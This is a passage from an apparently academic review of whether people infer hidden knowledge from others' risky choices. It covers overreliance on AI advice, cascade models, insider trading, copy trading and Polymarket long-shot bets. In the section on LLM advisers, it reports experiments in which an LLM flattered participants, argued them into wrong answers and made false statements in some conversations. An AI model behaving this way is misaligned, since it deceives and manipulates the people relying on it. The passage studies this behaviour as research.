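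The "I don't know" figures include blank responses and random typing, so part of the drop may come from people who were not trying and, with the AI, had something to write down. The correctness figures are better evidence of harm. Paid participants answered between 27% and 33% of the questions correctly without the AI, but only 14% to 17% with it. Many people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed, even though it cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the AI were usually right.

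### Showing people more of the machine's reasoning

An obvious remedy is to show people more about how the machine reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were fairly priced or overpriced. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only that verdict, while others also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

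The extra information made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong:

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% |

When the two separate verdicts matched, showing them raised agreement with correct advice from 71% to 80% and with wrong advice from 63% to 75%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so a match was no evidence that the AI was correct.

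Participants may have treated two matching verdicts as independent evidence, although both came from the same model. People who follow a crowd can make a similar error. Mishra and colleagues consider something like this explanation plausible but say their study can't establish it.

The main preregistered test, of whether the separate verdicts would make people's decisions more accurate, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.074). Written explanations did improve accuracy slightly (p = 0.025, one-sided test), by increasing agreement with an AI that was usually right. There was no sign that the explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

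The same experiment shows that people can rely too little on a machine while also accepting many of its errors. Participants in the four groups were right 62% to 67% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They rejected its advice on 31% of listings, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. In this case, choosing poorly when to defer was a bigger problem than deferring too much overall.

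### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

People may defer to a machine that is wrong for at least four reasons. They may be doing what they think the experimenter wants, saving effort, responding to a well-made argument, or acting on a belief that the machine knows more than they do. Only the last reason resembles the view that people infer hidden knowledge from others' choices, and it still differs if people hold the belief before the machine has done anything to justify it.

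Compliance is most plausible in the staged fire, for the reasons already given, and less plausible in the online studies. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. In most of the film studies, people had to ask for the AI's advice and could decline to answer. But people may still assume that an experimenter wouldn't offer them a useless tool, much as participants in the box studies may have taken the instructions as a hint to copy.

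Paying people for accuracy is one way to test for compliance, because someone who defers only out of politeness should stop when it costs them money. In the film studies, payment reduced reliance a little, which suggests that compliance is not the main cause there, although a larger payment might have reduced it further. But payment can't separate compliance from laziness, because it gives people a reason to overcome both.

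The evidence on effort is mostly indirect. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard were modestly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no more resistant. This suggests that willingness to examine an argument protects people more than knowledge does, but people who enjoy thinking may differ in other ways. An experiment could test the effort explanation more directly by making the machine's answers easier or harder to check while keeping their accuracy the same.

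The role of argument is clearer, because the third experiment by Jones and colleagues tested it with random assignment. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. On the fifth question, these messages persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. Much of the assistant's influence therefore came from what it said in conversation. Flattery may have contributed, since conversations in which the LLM flattered the participant were more likely to end in agreement, even after adjusting for how much the participant disagreed in their first message. However, Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random.

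Argument probably also explains much of the advantage that LLMs had over people. In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their adviser and others had an LLM, and all of them received feedback. Across all five questions, they ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

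The instructions called both the LLM and the human advisers "an advisor", so this is not a comparison between trust in machines and trust in people. The LLM's typical message was also about four times as long as a person's, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the LLM did so in about 5%.

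Of the participants advised by the LLM, 94% identified it as an AI, but this belief doesn't seem to explain its success. About half of those with a human adviser also thought their adviser was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who thought it was a person (51% and 47%, p = 0.64). If people deferred to anything they took for a machine, the human advisers mistaken for AI should have been more persuasive than the others. This is weak evidence, because participants made the judgement after the conversations and the groups were small. A proper test would give everyone the same messages and tell them, at random, that the messages came from a person or a machine, which none of these experiments did.

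Nevertheless, a popular explanation is that people defer to machines because they believe the machines are knowledgeable. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers who staged the fire, told Georgia Tech that people seem to overestimate how much robots know about the world and to think that robots never make mistakes. Penn State's *CAREER*, a project to develop robots that discourage too much trust, starts from the same idea.

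The best evidence for this view comes from the hints in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. These were one-line messages with no argument, and participants already had an answer they felt sure of, so switching saved them little effort. Even so, among participants who got no feedback, hints persuaded 19% when the assistant had always been right and 16% when it had always been wrong, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Compliance could explain this, but it doesn't explain why a bad record mattered once people could see it. With feedback, hints from the always-right assistant persuaded 25% of participants, while hints from the always-wrong one persuaded only 6%.

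Some people seem to follow a machine because they think it knows the answer, and to stop when they learn that it doesn't. A bare hint is the closest these experiments come to showing people what a machine would choose, although it is still advice rather than an example. It changed the minds of only about one person in six, far fewer than a conversation did.

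## Whether following a risk-taker is a mistake

In the inference view, following a well-informed risk-taker is a sensible use of evidence, but researchers who study overreliance often consider it an error. Part of the disagreement is about whom following harms. The central claim of the theory of information cascades is that following can be the best choice for each person and still lead the whole group to the wrong choice.

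### How sensible choices lock in a wrong one

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with 100 people and two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out their own, so they fall back on the 51% and also choose A. They would have chosen A whatever their own tip was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice. The third person is then in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

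Nobody in the queue made a mistake, and the second person was right to follow the first. But doing so left the 98 people behind them worse off. If the second person had followed their own tip instead, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everyone after.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often following others leads to the wrong choice. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs 0.5 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person sees all the earlier decisions and has a private tip about its value. Suppose the tips are right 75% of the time.

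The first person follows their tip, so seeing them adopt multiplies the odds that adopting is right by 3. If the second person's tip disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. After a first adoption, the second person therefore adopts 87.5% of the time if adopting is right and 62.5% of the time if it is wrong, so seeing them adopt multiplies the odds by 1.4. Two adoptions in a row make the odds 4.2 to 1. A third person with a tip against adopting divides these odds by 3, which leaves 1.4 to 1, and still adopts.

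From then on, everyone adopts regardless of their own tip, so further adoptions add no information and the odds stay at 4.2 to 1. That is a probability of 81%, so about one cascade in five is wrong. People acting alone would have been right 75% of the time, and people who could see all the earlier tips would eventually be almost certain. Following therefore helps the average person a little, but it leaves most of the group's information unused.

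An experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* supports the idea that extra imitators add little. Participants repeatedly guessed the colour of an urn. When they could see only one another's guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When they could also see one another's draws, the larger groups did better.

A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. If the first person's tip is right 76% of the time and everyone knows it, the second person defers when their tips conflict instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after them defers too. They are all then right 76% of the time, which is worse for everyone from the third person on than if the leader were no better informed. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior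 judges from following senior ones.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. In the 1992 model, a public tip slightly less reliable than one person's private tip can make people use their own tips again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private tips are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade without public tips. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one public tip arrives along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

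### A search with one right answer

Banerjee's formal model is closer to the box game than his restaurants are. People choose in turn from an endless range of assets, only one of which pays. Each person has a hunch with probability $\alpha$, and a hunch is right with probability $\beta$. Observers see which assets earlier people chose but not whether those people had a hunch. Someone without a hunch has nothing better to do than copy, and once two people have chosen the same asset, even most people with a hunch of their own should join them. The probability that nobody ever finds the right asset, however large the group, is

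$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

If half of all people have a hunch and half of the hunches are right, a large group whose members copy one another has a two-thirds chance that nearly everyone ends up with the right asset and a one-in-three chance of failing completely. If people could not see one another, about a quarter of them would have a correct hunch and the rest would get nothing. The average person is much better off in the group that copies, despite the risk that everyone fails.

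The group would do better still if the first few people had to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Wrong hunches are spread over infinitely many assets and almost never coincide, so two early choosers who pick the same asset are almost certainly right, and everyone else can safely follow them. Banerjee concludes that withholding information from early choosers can benefit society.

In these models, copying does harm because it hides followers' private information from those who come later. If followers have no private information, this harm disappears. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, study people who share the same goals and see every earlier choice. They show that if each person either knows the truth for certain or knows nothing, people who see only earlier choices do as well as they would if they could see all the earlier private information.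 The box game has this all-or-nothing structure, since its agents either know what is in the boxes or are guessing. An observer in that game has no private information, so copying can cost the observer money but cannot hide anything from those who come later.

### Following when some people would take the risk anyway

Antić and Pei also assume that people either know the truth or know nothing, but earlier choices are harder to interpret in their model because people with low costs take the risk whatever the truth is. For everyone else, the risk is worth taking only in the good state, when its return is high. People decide in turn, knowing their own cost but not anyone else's, and they see only the most recent choices.

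| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that a person knows the true state | 20% |
| $\gamma$ | Share of people with high costs | 50% |
| $m$ | Number of recent predecessors an observer sees | 2 |
| $x$ | Chance that an uninformed high-cost person joins a herd | 0 or 1 |

A herd here means that all $m$ of the people in view took the risk. Uninformed high-cost people never take it without seeing a herd, because anything less is too weak as evidence. (If the population also includes people who would never take the risk, following can make sense even when some predecessors declined.) Let $b = 1-\gamma$ be the share of people who would take the risk in the bad state if nobody imitated, and let $g = 1-\gamma+p\gamma$ be the share who would take it in the good state. The likelihood ratio of a herd, meaning how much more often observers see one in the good state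 than in the bad state, is

$$L = \left(\frac{g}{b}\right)^{m} \cdot \frac{1-(1-p)\,x\,(1-b^m)}{1-x\,(1-g^m)}$$

The first factor is the evidence from $m$ people who decide independently. The second is the effect of imitation, which equals 1 if nobody imitates.

Without imitation, only low-cost people take the risk in the bad state, and they are 50% of the population. In the good state, informed high-cost people, who are 20% of the other half, take it too, bringing the total to 60%. Two people in a row take the risk 36% of the time in the good state and 25% of the time in the bad state, so this is 1.44 times as likely in the good state.

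Now suppose that uninformed high-cost people always join a herd. In the good state, a herd never ends, because nobody has a reason to decline, so anyone who arrives long after the start will see one. In the bad state, the only people who decline after seeing a herd are informed high-cost people, who make up 10% of the population. A herd therefore lasts for ten observers on average, and it then takes another six people on average before two in a row take the risk again. Observers in the bad state thus see a herd 10 times out of 16, or 62.5% of the time. This makes seeing a herd 1/0.625, or 1.6, times as likely in the good state as in the bad state.

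So herds become more informative when more uninformed people join them, because observers see only the last two choices and can't tell how long a herd has lasted. A run of risky choices is usually short without imitation, but when people imitate, the two choices an observer sees are probably the end of a much longer run. Many informed people have had the chance to break a run that long, so a herd that is still going is indirect evidence that they did not.

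This result doesn't contradict the cascade models, because the assumptions differ in two ways. First, people in the cascade models see the whole sequence of choices, so they know exactly where imitation began and that later choices are worthless as evidence. Second, they have fallible tips of their own, which they ignore when they follow others. Antić and Pei's imitators have no tip to ignore, and their informed people never disregard what they know to follow a crowd.

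Sometimes following makes sense only because others do it. Suppose an uninformed high-cost person starts with a 40% belief in the good state and needs more than 50% to take the risk. Seeing a herd raises that belief to 49% if others in the same position never follow, so the person should decline, but to 52% if they always follow, so the person should join. Either habit can sustain itself, and Antić and Pei prove that following leaves nobody worse off on average.

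The example also shows that the gain can be small. The argument depends on the process having run for a long time, so someone who knows that the two people they see were the first to decide should use the ratio of 1.44, whatever later people do.

A further weakness is the assumption that informed people are never wrong. If they can be wrong, and imitation makes herds almost universal in the good state, someone with good news who sees nobody taking the risk has reason to doubt the news. Antić and Pei prove that people with very reliable but fallible information still act on it, provided that uninformed people don't need too much evidence before joining. But in this example the limit on that evidence is a likelihood ratio of 0.89, and their model always requires a ratio above 1, so the proof doesn't cover the example.

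### When nobody expected the risk

In the model so far, everyone knows that the risky action exists. Antić and Pei also analyse a version in which people are unaware of it until they learn the true state or see a recent predecessor take it. The idea comes from Banerjee's *The Economics of Rumours* (1993), in which people hear of an investment because someone else made it, but don't learn whether that person knew the returns or simply had a low cost.

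In this version, only an informed person can take the risk when none of the predecessors they can see did. An uninformed person with low costs would take it but hasn't thought of it. With the same numbers as before, 20% of people take the risk unprompted in the good state, since every informed person does. In the bad state, only the informed people with low costs do, which is 10%. Seeing someone take the risk unprompted therefore doubles the odds on the good state. If everyone had known about the option, the figures would have been 60% and 50%, and the same choice would have multiplied the odds by only 1.2.

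This is the closest formal counterpart to the idea that a surprising risk reveals hidden knowledge. In general, a fresh start multiplies the odds by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $1-\gamma$ is the share of people with low costs. It does not prove that the risk is good for the observer, because an informed person with low costs would also take it in the bad state.

An observer who has seen nobody take the risk should already be more doubtful than at the start, because somebody would probably have taken a good risk recently. The table includes this effect for someone who sees two people pass up the risk and a third take it, assuming that 20% of people are informed and that uninformed high-cost people do not join herds. The figures were calculated with Antić and Pei's formulas.

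| | Odds multiplied by the third choice alone | Odds multiplied by all three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Half have low costs, everyone knows the option | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Half have low costs, only informed people can start | 2 | 1.16 |
| 10% have low costs, everyone knows the option | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% have low costs, only informed people can start | 10 | 6.3 |

If half the population would take the risk for its own sake, seeing someone unexpectedly take it barely offsets the earlier lack of interest, but if few people would, it is strong evidence of hidden knowledge even after allowing for that lack of interest.

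All of this assumes that uninformed people cannot think of the risk themselves. If a quarter of uninformed low-cost people thought of it unprompted, the factor of 2 in the second row would fall to 1.5, and the factor of 10 in the last row to 5.5. The assumption is more plausible for an obscure investment than for the shares at the party, which any speculator could have decided to buy. It doesn't hold in the box game, where everyone can see the boxes and an 80-box gamble is informative because so few people would want to take it.

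Herds are also more informative in this version than in the original one. In the example, the ratio is 2.18 if uninformed high-cost people never join and 2.4 if they always do. But imitation now has a drawback. It keeps the option in public view, so fewer runs of risk-taking begin with someone who knew the truth. When people can see two predecessors, imitation lowers the ratio if more than half of the population is both uninformed and low-cost. For example, the ratio falls from 1.36 to 1.23 when 5% of people are informed and 70% have low costs.

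### When following pays

For an observer who sees a single risk-taker and knows that everyone was aware of the option, Antić and Pei's formula reduces to a simple test. Write $R^*$ for the likelihood ratio the observer needs before the risk is worth taking. Following pays if

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ge R^* - 1$$

The left side compares the number of discerning people, who take the risk only when it is a good one, with the number of indiscriminate people, who take it regardless. An observer who needs the odds that the risk is good to double should follow if there is at least one discerning person for every indiscriminate one. To go from a 5% probability to 50%, the odds must rise 19-fold, which requires at least 18 discerning people for every indiscriminate one.

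Informed people must therefore be common enough and reckless people rare enough, but the second condition often matters more. This table gives the likelihood ratio of a herd of two when everyone knows the option:

| Informed | Low-cost | Ratio if the uninformed never join | Ratio if they always join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 7.8 | 20.8 |
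| 5% | 10% | 2.1 | 6.0 |

Cutting the share of people who take the risk indiscriminately from 50% to 10% strengthens the evidence from a herd much more than raising the informed share from 20% to 50%. If only 10% take the risk indiscriminately, a herd can be good evidence even when just 5% of people are informed. This supports the intuition behind the inference view, because the more repellent a gamble is, the fewer people will take it indiscriminately.

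However, a herd can become less informative when more people are informed. Antić and Pei find cases where this happens as the informed share rises from 1% to 5%, if people are initially unaware of the option. With more informed people, the option rarely stops being visible to others, so fewer herds begin with someone who must have known the truth.

The choices must also be reasonably independent. When an observer sees four people take a risk, three of them may have simply copied the fourth. The experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants moved four at a time tested this severely. According to *Learning Through Imitation*, following hurt participants there because perfect reasoning sometimes meant doing the opposite of what earlier players had done, and they rarely did so.

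Finally, the agent's stakes must resemble the observer's. The people in Antić and Pei's model who lose little by taking a risk need not be foolish. A wealthy investor may buy a collapsing share for fun and be able to afford the loss, but a poorer observer who copies the purchase may lose their savings.

People pay attention to whether an agent values the same things as they do, at least when they can find out. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had 150 online participants steer an avatar around a grid to collect coloured gems. Each colour was worth different points to different players. Participants first watched two computer-controlled agents, one of which had the same values as they did. Later they could see which way each agent went, but not where the gems were. Of the 72 participants in this part of the experiment,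 63 followed the agent that shared their values. When new gems of unknown value appeared, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still moved more like that agent than the other.

The remaining 78 participants had a harder task. They saw two new agents, one of which made the same choices as the agent that shared their values, and then chose between gems of unknown value. In the first round 52 followed the new agent that was likelier to share their values, but in the second only 41 did, about as many as would by chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some were curious about the gem they had not yet tried. Many participants also seem to have misunderstood the task or lacked motivation, since 53 of the 150 said they used a random strategy at some point.

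These participants had seen the agents, or others like them, make earlier choices, but someone watching a stranger take one enormous risk has no such record.

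## Whether traders follow large bets that look like inside information

Some people in financial markets have inside information, and those who trade with them lose money if they miss the signs. If people outside the laboratory infer hidden knowledge from the large risks others take, they should do so in these markets.

### How a dealer should price a large order

A dealer who quotes prices for buying and selling a share will lose money by selling to someone who knows that good news is coming. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) models how dealers should protect themselves. In the model, informed traders prefer large orders because they profit on every share. Uninformed traders trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and only some of them want to trade large amounts. A large order is therefore more likely than a small one to come from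 someone with hidden knowledge.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $12 or $8, with equal probability, so it is worth $10 on average. Informed traders place 20 of every 100 orders, and 10 of those are large purchases by people who know the share is worth $12. Uninformed traders place the other 80 orders, and 8 of those are large purchases. The dealer can then expect 10 of every 18 large purchases to come from informed traders, so seeing one raises the probability that the trader is informed from 20% to 56%.

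If $I$ is the number of large purchases by informed buyers and $U$ is the number by uninformed ones, competition between dealers pushes the price of a large purchase to

$$10 + (12 - 10) \times \frac{I}{I+U}$$

which is $11.11 here. A small purchase still costs $10, because in this example only uninformed traders place small orders. The table shows what happens when large purchases by uninformed traders are rarer or more common.

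| Uninformed orders that are large purchases | Chance that a large buyer is informed | Price of a large purchase | Size at which informed buyers prefer the large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86% | $11.72 | 7.25 times the small order |
| 10% | 56% | $11.11 | 2.25 times |
| 30% | 29% | $10.59 | 1.4 times |

As in the box game, an action is stronger evidence of knowledge when fewer uninformed people would take it. The last column shows a complication that the box game lacks, which is that informed buyers may prefer small orders. In the middle row, an informed buyer makes $2 a share on a small order but only $0.89 on a large one, so the large order is worth placing only if it is at least 2.25 times as big. If it is smaller than that, some informed buyers switch to small orders, and dealers have to raise the price of those too.

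Dealers may also be unsure whether there is any news. If there is an even chance of news in the example, the price should fall from $11.11 after a large purchase to $10.94 if the next order is small. The small order makes news a little less likely, so it is also a little less likely that the earlier large purchase came from an informed trader.

A dealer who raises the price makes the inference without copying the trade, and the higher price removes most of the reward for copying. An onlooker who reaches the same conclusion must now pay about $11 for a share they think is worth about $11. In the box game, copying costs the same however obvious it is that the agent knows something. If traders inferred perfectly from what they could see, copying would earn nothing extra, so when field studies find profits from copying, this suggests that other traders have learned too little.

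Price data give the model some support. Glosten and Harris, in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, separated the temporary part of dealers' margins from the part that protects them against better-informed traders. Their results were consistent with the second part growing with order size. Dealers have another reason to charge more for large orders, since these leave them holding more or fewer shares than they want. Easley and O'Hara regard the relative importance of the two reasons as an empirical question.

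### How insiders avoid being noticed

An informed trader who understands all this has a reason to avoid large orders. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Becker Meets Kyle*, studied how people trade on illegal tips, using cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted. The cases covered more than 5,000 trades in 840 companies between 1995 and 2015. Someone who bought on receiving the tip and sold just after the public announcement would have made 32% on average, typically in about a month.

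Most of these insiders split their trades over time. Among those who did, the median trader spread them over 71% of the period between the tip and the announcement. The 20% or so who did not split their trades traded smaller amounts. On the days they traded, insiders still accounted for nearly 10% of the volume in the shares and 30% in options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price.

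Splitting a trade into smaller orders limits how far an insider's own buying pushes up the price, and it may help the insider escape prosecution. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that traders who faced greater legal risk split their trades more and placed smaller orders. After a 2014 court ruling narrowed insider-trading law, the average insider traded larger quantities. However, the sample contains only people the SEC pursued, and the SEC may never have noticed those who hid their trades best.

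When enough informed traders place small orders, order size can stop being a useful signal. Suppose that only a fifth of the informed buyers in the example place large orders and the rest place small ones. Suppose also that half of the uninformed orders are purchases, with four small purchases for every large one. The chance that a buyer is informed is then 20% for large and small orders alike. In Easley and O'Hara's model, informed traders would not behave this way, because they would earn more from large orders at the same price per share, but fear of prosecution could lead them to place small orders anyway.

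Barclay and Warner found that medium-sized trades accounted for most of the cumulative change in share prices in a sample of New York Stock Exchange companies, although small trades were the most common. This suggests that informed traders favoured medium-sized orders over the largest ones, which is consistent with trying to conceal what they knew.

A careful insider would not normally place a single enormous bet, though doing so makes more sense when time is short. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that insiders split their trades about 18% less when the news could break without warning, as with a merger, than when the company had scheduled its announcement.

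### Copying company insiders

Company directors and executives can also trade their own company's shares legally if they report the trades. The SEC publishes the reports, so anyone can copy the trades.

Bettis, Vickrey and Vickrey (1997), in *Mimickers of Corporate Insiders Who Make Large-Volume Trades*, studied large insider trades, which should be the most revealing if size is a signal. They concluded that outsiders could earn significant abnormal returns (returns above those normally expected from such shares) by copying these trades after insiders had reported them, even after trading costs.

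Most earlier studies had found that copying did not pay. In Rozeff and Zaman's 1988 study, whose abstract Inside Arbitrage reproduces, adjusting for company size and price-to-earnings ratio removed half of the copiers' apparent profit, and trading costs of 2% eliminated the rest. Their study was not limited to large trades, which may be one reason Bettis and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

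Insiders' purchases seem to be much more informative than their sales. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser estimated that insiders' purchases earned them abnormal returns of more than 6% a year, while their sales earned no significant abnormal returns. Someone copying them would have to wait for the trades to be reported, and so would miss part of these returns. The Los Angeles Times' *Tracking the Insiders* reports that from 1975 to 1996, shares with more insider buying than selling in a given month beat the market by 4.5% over the next year.

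The inference view explains this difference well. An executive might sell shares to buy a house or to avoid having too much money in one company. Buying more shares is harder to explain without good news, because the executive's salary already depends on the company.

But these studies calculate what a copier would have earned, without showing that anyone copied. *Are Insiders' Trades Informative?* (2001) looked at how the market reacted, and found very little movement either when insiders traded or when they reported their trades. Insiders' trades did predict later returns, mainly in smaller companies. This looks like under-inference, since the information was public and prices were slow to reflect it. However, small companies' shares are often expensive to trade, so some observers may have understood the signal and decided that acting on it wasn't worth the cost.

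*Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets* (2018) provides better evidence of real followers. It studied a newsletter that recommended shares after heavy trading by insiders. Prices and trading volume rose when the newsletter recommended a share, even though it had a limited reach and took its information from public SEC filings. Some people evidently acted once the newsletter had pointed out the insiders' trades. They may have reasoned about what the insiders knew, or simply trusted the newsletter to pick good shares.

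### Copying the top earner

Online platforms let investors copy one another automatically. On eToro, one of the largest, a user can set aside money to copy every trade another user makes. These platforms usually rank traders by past performance, so people may copy an account because it has made money rather than because its latest bet suggests hidden knowledge.

In *Copy trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) tested how copy-trading platforms affect risk-taking. According to their 2018 working paper, 176 people at the University of Heidelberg chose among four assets whose prices moved at random. The safest always paid 100. The riskiest also started at 100 and could rise fast, but in each of 40 periods it had a 4% chance of crashing to 50 for good, which adds up to about an 80% chance of a crash by the end. Participants knew the odds for every asset and could simulate its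 price as often as they liked before choosing.

Everyone played two rounds, and the treatments differed only in the second. The baseline group played again. The information group first saw a list of all 80 baseline participants' choices and profits from the first round, with the highest earner at the top. The copying group saw the same list and could also click to copy someone on it and receive whatever that person had earned in the second round.

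| Group | Participants | Chose the riskiest asset in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 32% |
| Information | 48 | 48% |
| Copying | 48 | 65% |

The last figure includes people who copied someone who had held the riskiest asset in the first round. In a lottery task at the start, only 3 of the 176 participants showed enough appetite for risk to make this asset a sensible choice. But the baseline group's share also doubled from 15% in the first round, so experience alone made people bolder.

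Seeing the list clearly increased risk-taking (p = 0.014 for the difference in choices between the information and baseline groups). The copy button's additional effect is less certain. In the copying group, 31 of 48 people chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had, compared with 23 of 48 in the information group. A simple test on these counts gives p = 0.10.

Of the 17 people who copied someone, 12 chose the top earner and 15 chose someone who had held the riskiest asset. The copiers had almost no reason to think these people knew anything special, because the instructions explained that the people on the list had been in the same situation and were playing for the first time. According to the working paper, the design also made the role of luck very noticeable. The copiers seem to have been imitating lucky winners rather than inferring hidden knowledge, although some may still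 have credited the top earner with skill.

Participants who had been more cautious in the lottery task were more likely to copy, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Some copiers may have wanted to hand over a difficult decision, since people who simply wanted more risk could have chosen the riskiest asset themselves. The copying group ended up with the highest average earnings, but this was luck, because the top earner switched to a much safer asset in the second round and did well.

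Copying on real platforms may involve more inference than this, because investors there may be more optimistic about the skill and information of the people they copy, as Apesteguia and colleagues point out. In May 2018, only about one in 80 of eToro's ranked traders had any copiers, and the most popular 5% of those accounted for 93% of the copying. This concentration could arise because investors believe the same few traders are skilled, or because they all look at the top of the same ranking.

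### Long-shot bets before military strikes

Traders in prediction markets are in a situation closer to the party guest's. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Its international platform records wagers on a public blockchain, so anyone can see a large bet come in without knowing who placed it.

A modest suspicion of inside information can be enough to justify copying such a bet. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents, which is fair given public information, and an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that the bettor knows the event will happen. The observer should then put the event's probability at 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%, and be willing to pay up to 40 cents. Copying the 80-box gamble required about a 75% chance that the gambler had inside knowledge. The threshold was higher because that gamble was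 terrible for anyone without such knowledge, while a fairly priced long shot is not. But the opportunity lasts only until other traders push up the price.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets from 12,355 Polymarket accounts. NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"* explains that a bet counted as a long shot if someone put at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome with odds of 35% or less. The study labelled 556 accounts "Orcas". These were typically new accounts that quickly won a long-shot bet in a niche market where insiders might have an advantage, and many then cashed out and disappeared. Among them were 152 exceptionally successful accounts that bet on military and defence markets. Together they made $8 million, and they won 97.2% of the time on average.

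That win rate is much weaker evidence of inside information than it appears, because the researchers picked these wallets partly for their success. If 1,000 people each open an account and place one bet with a 20% chance of winning, about 200 will have a perfect record by luck. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective acknowledges that luck could explain some of the pattern. The win rate also doesn't show how well a copier would have done, since someone watching a new account place its first large bet can't know whether it will win.

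The study also found signs that other traders follow these wallets. Hours before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, an Orca bet on military action. An automated account then bet $200,000 on the same outcome, and another large trader bet $100,000. Before the US and Israeli air strikes on Tehran in February 2026, similar bets appeared to prompt a flurry of bets by large traders and automated accounts that had not previously made long-shot bets on that outcome.

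The blockchain records the bets and their order, but not whether the first bettor had secret information or whether the later ones were copying. The later bettors might have responded to the same news or rumours, or just to the rising price, and one person can control several wallets. To show that large traders follow suspicious bets in particular, one would also need to know how often they bet on the same side after ordinary large bets and after suspicious-looking bets that lost.

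If traders were copying these bets, they were probably not responding to past gains. A new account has no record of success, so observers must judge mostly by the bet's size, timing and subject. This makes the Polymarket cases better potential evidence for the inference view than the copy-trading experiment, where participants saw a ranking of past profits. The automated accounts are harder to interpret because their owners may have programmed them to look for signs of inside information, or merely to follow any large order.

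In the best-known criminal case, US prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, in April 2026 with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he made $400,000, and he has pleaded not guilty. His wallet was not among the 152 because he had built up his position more slowly. If the allegation is true, an observer looking for sudden large bets would have missed an insider, much as dealers can miss one who splits an order.

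People can also suspect inside information when a bet has a more ordinary explanation. After *The New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on US Senate races, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, found that the trader had a broader trading history that suggested other explanations. One winning bet looks much less like inside information if the same person places many others. Anyone who had copied these winning bets would have made money whether or not the trader knew anything, so a copier's profit is poor evidence that the trader had inside information.

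## Whether people would credit a machine's extreme risk with hidden knowledge

Automated accounts already place large bets on Polymarket, where anyone can watch them. People in the box studies often copied a gambler who might have known something, and people in the overreliance studies often followed machines that were wrong. Together, these findings don't show that people would follow a machine's wild bet even more readily than a person's, because they come from different situations and some of what makes a human gamble informative may not apply to a machine.

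### Advice and example

In most studies of overreliance, a machine advises the person using it. In the box game, the agent instead bets for itself, and the observer interprets the bet.

Advice can persuade through its arguments, as it did in the 2026 experiments with LLMs. An agent's example contains no argument and is evidence only because the agent would lose something by being wrong. That can make it more convincing than advice. A program that buys shares for its owner's account, like the overheard speaker at the party, isn't trying to persuade the onlooker.

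But an observer may doubt that a machine has anything to lose, and might instead consider what its owner could lose. A firm whose program bets $200,000 will bear any loss, so it presumably wouldn't let the program bet without relevant knowledge. The observer would then be inferring knowledge from the firm's risk rather than the machine's, which works only if the firm is paying attention to what its program does.

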